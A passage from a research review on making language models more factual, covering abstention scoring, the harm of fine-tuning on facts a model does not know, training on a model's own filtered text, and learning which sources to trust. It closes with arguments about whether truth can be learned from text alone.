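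If every question has an answer, a model that trains on the set for long enough can memorize all the answers, and abstaining will never raise its score. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 questions are unanswerable, the model has memorized the other 90,000 answers, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model always answers, it averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per question. If it abstains on the unanswerable ones, it averages 0.9. Without those questions, both strategies would average 1, and training would not favor the more cautious one.

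The unanswerable questions should resemble the answerable ones. If they all ask how many fingers someone is holding up, the model can learn to abstain on questions about fingers. A better pair of questions would ask for the birthdays of two minor officials, only one of which has been published.

A formal argument also supports including labelled false answers when training a model to detect errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for an abstract version of the task, that detection is generally impossible from correct statements alone but becomes possible with labelled false ones. The proof doesn't establish how many false statements are needed. The model's own wrong answers are a convenient source, and Terven and colleagues used them for this purpose.

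Penalties for wrong answers increase the effect of answer-key mistakes on scores. If a share e of the key is wrong and the threshold is t, a model that answers every question correctly will average 1 − e/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.9, an error rate of 3%, which Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, lowers that average from 1 to 0.7. An error rate of 10% lowers it to 0, the same score as a model that always abstains.

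## Fine-tuning on correct answers the model does not know

The theorem about error-free corpora concerns pretraining, but developers are more likely to use a curated set in fine-tuning. There, training a model on a correct answer can make it less accurate on other questions if it has never learned the fact behind that answer.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this effect in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. Their questions, drawn from the Wikidata database, covered simple facts such as a place's location or a company's founder. Before fine-tuning, they put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers drawn at random from its probabilities, or 170 answers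 per question in total.

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Right only in some random draws | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
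| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and fine-tuned the model on each. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts were harmless, and removing them made almost no difference. With further training the model learned them too, and its test accuracy fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

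accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With such a set, accuracy actually fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of 50 passes. It also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training set. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it lose some correct answers about who founded what.

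Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes, the model answered 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98% after 50 passes on highly known facts. But training on "maybe known" facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), because it made the model more reliable on facts it already knew but recalled inconsistently.

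### Which unknown facts do the most harm

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown to it. They kept half of the 2,000 known people for testing, then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes.

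When the questions about birth years concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 55% to 25%. Its accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only one to three points. Larger models had the same problem. In a version with 32 billion weights, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by an average of 74% of its original value.

The overall share of unknown facts mattered less than whether the model knew any answers of a given type. A few unknown birth years did much more harm when the training set contained no birth years the model knew. In a curated set, a small section on a subject entirely new to the model could therefore do more harm than its size suggests.

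The order of training mattered as well. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, whereas shuffling the same data gave worse results. The final stage even helped with attributes it didn't cover. Much of the lost knowledge must still have been in the weights, since that stage could not have taught it again.

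### Why unfamiliar facts lead to invention

The usual explanation is that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has never learned about a man named John Estes. The model is fine-tuned on a question about when Estes was born, with the correct answer, 1987. Nothing in its weights points to that year, but it can still lower its loss by giving a plausible year whenever it is asked when an unfamiliar person was born.

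Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among 100 years. Its loss on "1987" is −ln 0.005, or 5.3. If it stops abstaining and divides all the probability equally among the years, the loss falls to 4.6, although it has learned nothing about Estes. A few examples can teach it to guess, while memorizing each date takes many passes.

Results from Dang and colleagues fit this account. They measured attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. The errors also spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by about 17% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by about 7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

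Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue for a different cause, interference between similar names. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had reliably known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points. To find out why, they taught the model new facts about two kinds of invented place. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had no prior knowledge to support the answers about either kind, and it learned both sets completely.

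| New facts | Drop with realistic names | Drop with random codes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 39 points | At most 4 points |

Names that were partly realistic and partly code caused drops in between. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which each place has a vector k and each country a vector u. One training step on a new place with the answer a changes the score of country y for an old place by

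η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the size of the step, ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of Greece also rises for Milan, because the vectors of the two names overlap. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so it does less damage.

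The experiment shows that a lack of support can't be the only cause of lost knowledge. It doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right and didn't test whether it became more likely to guess about people or places it had never known. A model might also learn to guess only about names that look like codes, which would leave its answers about real names unaffected. Interference probably explains much of the forgetting, but the habit of guessing may still explain new fabrications.

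### Verified text and the model's own text

These experiments used short answers, but similar results appear when models write whole paragraphs. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had Llama 2 write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. 55% of its claims were correct with the documents, and 39% were correct without them. Yet fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model (36%) than fine-tuning on the less accurate ones (38%).

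The difference was much larger when they trained the model to prefer one biography over another. Training it to prefer text based on documents to its own text reduced accuracy to 24%. When both biographies came from the model and software picked the more accurate one, accuracy rose to 42%.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, by Newman and colleagues, has the most detailed comparison of gold data with text from the model itself. Gold data is text that people wrote or checked and that researchers treat as correct, and in this study it came from Wikipedia. For the model's own text, they sampled ten answers to each prompt, such as a request for a biography of George Washington, and split the answers into single claims.

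They then filtered the claims with either an external or an internal filter. The external filter was a program that compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. To make the comparison fair, they used the same number of claims in each version of a training text. If no claims survived, they trained the model on a refusal.

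These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on biographies of people who were not in the training data:

| Fine-tuning data | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Gold | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Gold, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
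| Own text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Gold data did only slightly better than randomly chosen claims from the model's own text, most of which were presumably false. Much of the improvement from 29.6% to 54.9% may therefore have come from the model writing less and declining more often, rather than from the accuracy of the training data.

Fine-tuning on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, removed most of the false claims but also about two-thirds of the correct ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 18 correct and 44 false claims per request before fine-tuning, and 6 correct and 2 false afterward. Fine-tuning on gold data left about 4 correct and 3 false claims, so it did worse on both counts at a similar length.

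The advantage over gold data appeared in all nine combinations of model and subject:

| Subject | Model | No fine-tuning | Gold | Own text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6% | 54.9% | 76.6% |
| | Gemma | 25.5% | 36.2% | 62.1% |
| | Llama 2 | 31.6% | 32.9% | 65.9% |
| Book and film plots | Mistral | 13.6% | 34.4% | 70.9% |
| | Gemma | 28.7% | 21.4% | 52.3% |
| | Llama 2 | 47.4% | 25.8% | 59.2% |
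| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6% | 56.8% | 68.8% |
| | Gemma | 43.6% | 44.1% | 60.7% |
| | Llama 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 65.1% |

For Gemma and Llama 2, training on correct plot summaries made the models less accurate than they had been without it.

Newman and colleagues think gold data contains more claims the model has never learned. In line with this, filtering gold biographies with a probe raised Mistral's accuracy by 26 points for the rarest quarter of names but only 9 for the most common. Gemma's accuracy, however, rose by 9 points in both groups.

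On the models' own text, the probe outperformed the external filter by 8 points at most, and by almost nothing for Llama 2 on plots. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed, so part of its advantage may come from vaguer training text. The probe may also detect familiarity more than truth, which would work equally well for this purpose.

The method still needs some checked text. Training the probe for biographies took claims about 250 people, far fewer than the 7,207 people in the training set, and software had labelled those claims using Wikipedia. Some of the benefit carried over between subjects, since a Mistral model trained on plots got 68.6% of its claims in biographies right. But the method can't teach a model facts it lacks, and teaching such facts is one of the main reasons to build a curated set.

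### Separating facts from the skill of answering

Liu and colleagues propose Prereq-Tune, which teaches a model the facts before teaching it to answer. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains two small sets of additional weights, a knowledge module and a skill module. The knowledge module first learns the necessary facts from paraphrased statements. With that module in place, the skill module learns to write the answers. Because the model can now recall that John Estes was born in 1987, training no longer rewards a guess. Developers then remove the knowledge module and keep the skill module.

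The method also works with invented people. Liu and colleagues trained several knowledge modules, each on different facts about the same people, and one skill module to work with all of them. The skill module could fit the training answers only by using the facts in whichever knowledge module was present.

Llama 3 8B then wrote biographies of real people in which 45.3% of the claims were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same invented people gave 15.4%. The benefit was smaller for short trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.9%. Restricting ordinary fine-tuning to people the model already knew about was simpler and achieved about two-thirds of the gain on biographies.

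Removing the knowledge module also removes the curated facts. Developers could leave the module in place to keep them, and a test on invented people suggests that this would work. When two modules held conflicting facts about the same person, the model's answers matched whichever module was installed about 95% of the time. A module of facts about real people might still interfere with what the model already knows.

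To add facts to the main weights, Kaplan and colleagues train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then penalize later training for moving the model's predictions away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. On ordinary instruction data, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. Like the similar penalty that Marek and colleagues tested, this one would presumably preserve old errors too.

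### Matching the data to one model

Developers can also keep the unknown questions and change the answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it was trained on the real answers. Extra training also stopped reducing the accuracy of the answers it gave.

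Microsoft did something similar for phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), without such training the model would almost never decline a question it couldn't answer, even when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. The developers asked phi-4 each question in a trivia set several times. If its answers were usually right, they trained it on the correct answer, and if they were usually wrong, on a refusal.

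They also had GPT-4o turn the questions into plausible ones that nobody could answer. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" became the same question about an Edgar Greenwood, and the right reply was a refusal. In a further stage, they trained the model to favor correct answers over refusals, and refusals over wrong answers.

OSS Report's *phi 4*, a summary of the model's results, reports that the training raised the share of SimpleQA questions the model declined from 3% to 81% and cut wrong answers from 90% to 16%. Right answers must have fallen too, from about 7% to 3%. Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when someone asks about a plausible name.

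### Teaching the facts earlier

The phi-4 developers tried to pack as many facts as possible into pretraining and afterwards taught the model the limits of its knowledge. Developers could follow the same plan with a curated set by turning each answer into many varied texts. With 50 texts per fact and 50 tokens per text, 100,000 facts would come to 250 million tokens. That is 0.25% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, so they would fit easily.

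Fine-tuning alone seems to be a poor way to give a model new facts it can use. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on a specialized subject reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

But moving the same questions to an earlier training stage doesn't remove the risk. When Dang and colleagues continued pretraining on bare questions and answers about unknown people, accuracy on other people's birth years fell from 82% to 13% in their largest run. The damage was mild in a short run and grew with the number of updates. The reworded biographies had taught facts much better, so the form of the text probably matters more than the training stage.

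### One dataset for every model

Whether a fact is known depends on the model. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted about 169,000 questions for two models of similar size. Qwen2-7B never answered 71,855 of them correctly, and Llama 3 8B never answered 67,324 correctly, but these may not be the same questions. The number of unknown facts also differs among leading models, as their scores on SimpleQA Verified show.

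The labels also go out of date as soon as training begins. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 on its "maybe known" facts, about a fifth of the "highly known" questions had dropped to a lower category, and about 2,500 "unknown" questions had moved to a higher one. Random variation between tests accounts for part of this, but the researchers attribute much of it to the training.

A single curated set can therefore supply the questions, answers and evidence for every model, but each developer would have to test its own model on the questions and then decide which answers to train on directly, which to teach through varied texts and which to replace with "I don't know". Testing a model on a million questions with the method that Gekhman and colleagues used would require 170 million short answers from each new model. Software can run this test without more human checking, since the answer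 key stays the same. The list of settled facts that Ilina and colleagues propose would need less sorting, because most models already know facts such as "1% of 8 billion is 80 million".

Sorting questions by whether the model answers them correctly works less well for popular misconceptions, the errors that a curated set is best suited to correct. A model that always repeats the myth that we use only 10% of our brains never gives the right answer, so the question counts as unknown, just like one about an obscure village. The phi-4 method would train the model to decline it. But the model has probably read the correction many times, and training on the correct answer might make it more likely to use what it has read. Developers would need to separate misconceptions from gaps in knowledge, for example by checking whether the model repeats the same wrong answer or gives a different one each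 time.

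## Using checked answers to teach a model which sources to trust

Fine-tuning a model on answers it hasn't already learned can make its other answers worse, and no curated set could hold every answer. Both problems would shrink if the set only had to teach the model which other texts are reliable. Checkers would establish the answers to some questions, the model would learn which sources agree with those answers, and it would then rely on those sources for all other questions. Nobody would have to label paragraphs as true or false or delete unreliable text.

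In principle, this needs very few checked answers. Suppose one kind of website is right 95% of the time and another kind 70%. If a site gets 19 out of 20 checked claims right, that result is about 55 times as likely for the better kind of site as for the worse. Now suppose two such sites disagree about something nobody has checked, only two answers are possible, and the sites make their errors independently. The better site is then right with probability

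(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.89.

A statistician could use checked answers to rate a list of sites by reliability, but a language model learns only to predict tokens, and its loss has no term for keeping such a list.

### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that ordinary training does have a weak effect of this kind. They took 4,000 famous people from a biographical database and replaced their names with aliases made of random letters. The training text contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with "definitions" stating whom an alias stood for. Each definition included one of two source tags, also random strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand.

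| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, definition only | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |

In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other tag never did. A definition and its related answers were separate training texts, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

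For example, the model met the alias "qwe" only in the second stage, in a definition that linked it to Marie Curie and carried the unreliable tag. No training question mentioned qwe. When the researchers then asked what qwe did, a model that had absorbed the definition would answer "scientist", whereas one that had learned to distrust the tag might answer "king". Nothing in the second stage showed that the definition was wrong, so any distrust had to come from how accurate the tagged definitions of other people had been.

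The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open model. Each tag appeared in the definitions of 1,000 people in the first stage and about 320 in the second. Each person had six questions, on matters such as occupation and nationality, and the model trained on five of them in the first stage. The researchers ran everything 20 times with new aliases, tags and groupings. The model's answers followed the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag, a difference the researchers describe as "small but significant". The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce both about equally well and differed only in how much it used them to answer questions.

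The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. One would expect this, because a model can detect that defining abc as Socrates conflicts with the answers only if it has already learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If g_d is the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient on a related question, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the question's loss by about

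−η g_d · g_q.

When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. After the first stage, the gradients were better aligned for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag. The researchers don't consider this conclusive. They also found that the effect weakened with larger batches (the groups of texts a model processes before each update), though all the other results got worse too.

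Real sources are sometimes wrong, so the researchers varied how often the tags correctly predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. At 50%, the tags made no difference, and their effect grew as they became more predictive. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were true. A model could likewise absorb a generally accurate website's occasional errors more readily, even on questions that the curated set answers correctly.

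When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags was wider than on the other questions. But the model did better still on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before the second stage, and the researchers say they are unsure why. When they trained on the text of both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the third. The third tag matters for the proposal because most websites would resemble it, with few or no checked answers bearing on them. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that a model learns to favor sources with a good record over those with a bad one than that it learns to favor them over unknown sources.

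### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Most web text reaches a model without a source tag, but its style can serve as one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models already favour some styles. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper-style version and in Paris in 1803, "once upon a time", in the novel-style version. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on five biographies of each version, then measured to which version the model assigned a higher probability in short, plain sentences. A score of 50% means no preference.

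| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

These preferences are modest and vary by subject. The preference for newspapers over novels held in 80.1% of cases for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. It persisted when the test sentences were worded like a novel, so matching styles doesn't fully explain it. Among Pythia models, larger ones had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

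To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues created a new one. They invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and began biographies with phrases such as "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some of the people, the training text included one biography from each group, with conflicting facts, and up to ten more that named no source and supported either A's version or B's. The researchers tested the model on the rest of the people, for whom it had seen only the two conflicting biographies.

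When the extra biographies were split 5 to 5, the model had almost no preference. As the split moved towards 9 to 1 in favour of A, the model's answers about the other people increasingly followed A. It also learned a subtler cue, whether a fictional magazine's volume number was above or below 1,000. An even split of supporting texts erased the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels, and a 9-to-1 split in favour of novels reversed it.

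The proposal relies on this mechanism, with the curated set in place of the extra biographies. But all the people were invented, so neither version was true, and the model had learned which source agreed with most of the other text.

### When the majority is wrong

Agreement with other text is a good guide to accuracy when most of that text is accurate, but a bad one for popular misconceptions. A well-edited health site that repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains agrees with many other pages, and its polished style makes it look even more reliable. A site that corrects the myth may look like the outlier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

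Errors do less harm when they are inconsistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability that it divided between that solution and all the possible wrong ones. Matching the training text would give 50%. When the mistakes followed a single false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, falling below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. With another false rule, which made only the first multiplication wrong, the correct solution got 55.6%, so a model can still favour the correct solution when the errors are consistent. But people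 who repeat the brain myth all give the same figure, so the myth is more like a false rule than a random mistake.

Copying makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, the site that is right 95% of the time says Canberra and a site that is right 70% of the time says Sydney, which gives Canberra a probability of 89%. If four 70% sites independently say Sydney, the probability falls to 39%. But if three of those sites copied the fourth, it should stay at 89%. The training loss counts every copy as another text, so developers would have to remove the duplicates first, and paraphrased copies are hard to find.

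Models make a similar mistake with text in their prompts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, buildings and organisations. Overall, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models favoured it over the government's. Putting two users' names above a single table had little effect, and the models still favoured the government.

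Fine-tuning one of the smaller models and instructing it to consider credibility reduced this repetition effect by up to 79%. This suggests training can correct the fault, at least for exact copies in a prompt.

It is also unclear how much apparent credibility matters in realistic text. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents supporting false claims to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none, and found that this made no difference to how far the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened the effect on some tests, but consistent and direct support for the claim mattered more. Unlike in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the documents all supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources.

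### Web addresses in pretraining

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, attributes models' poor results partly to pretraining on text without source information, which leaves them to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style. Developers could add this information, since they usually know which website a page came from.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a formula for the difference this makes. Without a tag, the model's prediction is an average over the sources that the text might come from:

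P(next token | text) = Σ_f P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text),

where f is a source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. In the Canberra example, reference pages always gave the right answer and casual comments gave it 40% of the time. If a question's wording suggests a 30% chance of a reference page, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. A tag for reference pages removes the guesswork and raises this to 1.

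Gao and colleagues, whose invented quiz address improved answers to common-knowledge questions, put each page's website name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion to reach the same average. On TruthfulQA the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, about 27 more of the 817 questions. However, that result comes from a single training run, and the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%.

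Replacing each website's name with a random code worked just as well. The model therefore only needed to know which pages came from the same website, and didn't need to recognise a name like "wikipedia.org". Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, but their results can't distinguish between them. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, which would support the proposal. Or it may organise its knowledge better by source without learning anything about the sources' quality.

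Later experiments found gains of similar size, but only under some conditions. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. With full web addresses, the average on nine tests rose from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, it rose only to 46.9%. Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because the data, models and test software differed.

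Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same set-up to compare other kinds of information:

| Information before each text | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, in steps of a tenth | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

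Only the detailed information helped, and combining addresses with detailed quality scores brought no further gain. The scores came from a classifier that rated how educational a page was, so the table doesn't show what a score for accuracy would do. But it suggests that a tag with a few broad grades of reliability might add little to what the model can already infer from the text.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer to testing conflicting facts. They trained models on news articles preceded by the web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Including this information in both training and prompts raised accuracy on questions that didn't name the country by 6.7 percentage points for a model with one billion weights and 9.2 for one with three billion. Much of the benefit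 may have come from the prompts. When the prompt gave the location, the larger model switched correctly between two countries 24.1% of the time if it had also been trained with locations, compared with 21.4% if it hadn't. Each answer was right in some country, so the models had to learn where a fact applied, which is easier than learning which source was wrong.

At least one large model has already been trained with such tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a readable label before each pretraining text to make training more efficient. The label gives the text's content type, language, subject area and source.

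None of these pretraining experiments measured whether a model's answers follow the more accurate source when two disagree, and none used checked answers to show the model which source was more accurate. Gao and colleagues also didn't study how their method interacts with the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, so the gains might disappear during that training.

### Choosing the questions and the order of training

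A dataset for teaching a model which sources to trust would need different questions from one meant to supply facts. Nearly every website gets the capital of France right, so checking that answer reveals almost nothing about a site's reliability. Useful questions are ones on which sources differ, especially questions about misconceptions that polished and popular sites repeat. They should also cover many subjects, since a newspaper may be excellent on football results and poor on nutrition. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that credibility depends on the claim, which is a basic limitation of giving each source one rating.

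The source information should come before the claim. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise found that a tag placed last had no effect on questions about the name behind an alias.

The order of training is a bigger obstacle. In the experiments with aliases, the model learned each tag's track record before it saw the new definitions, or at the same time. Developers usually pretrain on the web first and add checked answers near the end, when the model has already absorbed most of what its sources claim. They could mix the checked answers into pretraining, or train on tagged web text again after the checked answers.

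Mixing the checked answers into pretraining poses a problem of scale, because they would be only a tiny fraction of the text. The first stage of the alias experiment had five checked answers for every definition, and Li and colleagues needed a clear majority of supporting texts to create a strong preference. A second round of training on tagged pages, chosen to cover the same subjects as the checked answers, would bring the proportions much closer to those in the experiments.

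## Whether truth can be learned from text alone

A model receives both checked answers and source tags as text. Some linguists argue that a system with only text can't learn what words mean. But a curated dataset is meant to teach which statements are true, and knowing that is different from understanding them. The linguists' argument, even if correct, therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn truth from text.

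### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the linguists' argument with a story. A and B live on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages in English through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A doesn't notice the difference. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no way to connect the words "bear" and "stick" with real bears and sticks.

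Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers want to communicate with them. The octopus receives only the expressions, so more messages don't help it learn what they mean. They say the same of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but not on any program's inputs and outputs.

The argument has held up better as philosophy than as a prediction. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice on such questions. Defenders of the argument can still say that the reader supplies the meaning, as A did with the octopus's compliments, or that chatbots now learn from pictures and human ratings as well as text.

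Bender and Koller address truth only in a brief warning that what a speaker means is not the same as what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. A system might give right answers without contact with the world. An octopus that overheard enough talk about Australia, for example, could learn to name Canberra as the capital without knowing what a city is. Contact with the world also doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Someone can understand the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and wrongly believe it, and people with ordinary experience of the world repeat the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains.

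The octopus cannot check what A and B tell each other, so it is only as accurate as they are. If both think that coconuts sink, no message on the cable will correct the error until one of them drops a coconut in the sea and reports the result.

A curated set would give a model somewhat more to learn from than text alone. Bender and Koller accept that their argument doesn't cover datasets in which people have marked how one text relates to another, such as whether a conclusion follows from a passage. These datasets contain more than form, so a model might learn some meaning from them. The label "true" on a checked answer is similar, because somebody compared the answer with evidence before labelling it.

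### What perfect assertions could teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this debate in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagine a learner that can check, without error, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The results of these checks stand for the assertions in ordinary text, such as a programmer's test that x equals 3 or the sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". They think it is reasonable to expect people to assert true things more often than false ones.

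Their first theorem concerns languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In arithmetic, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first match. The position of that string in the list serves as the meaning of "2+6". The search for "8" stops at the same string, so the learner treats the two expressions as equal. It can reproduce every equality in the language this way without counting any objects.

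The second theorem concerns languages in which values depend on context. Suppose the programs in a language compare a visible number n with a number M that isn't shown in the text. For any n, the learner can ask whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "true". If it has tried every n up to a million and the answer was always yes, M could be 1,000,001 or infinite. However many questions the learner asks, it can't tell an infinite M from a finite one larger than every n it has tried.

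The definition allows no mistakes in any context, so a single error counts as failure. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect English to be harder than code, because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

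*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing standard with approximate recovery of what speakers mean, and also finds that text lacks the necessary grounding. It suggests that models still do well on some tests of meaning because wording often correlates closely with meaning.

Both theorems by Merrill and colleagues assume that every assertion the learner receives is true, and this is their most important feature for the proposal. A curated set is an attempt to supply such assertions. The learner in the first theorem has no way to reject false ones. If its source equates "the capital of Australia" with "Sydney", it will treat the two as equivalent.

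### Text as a trace

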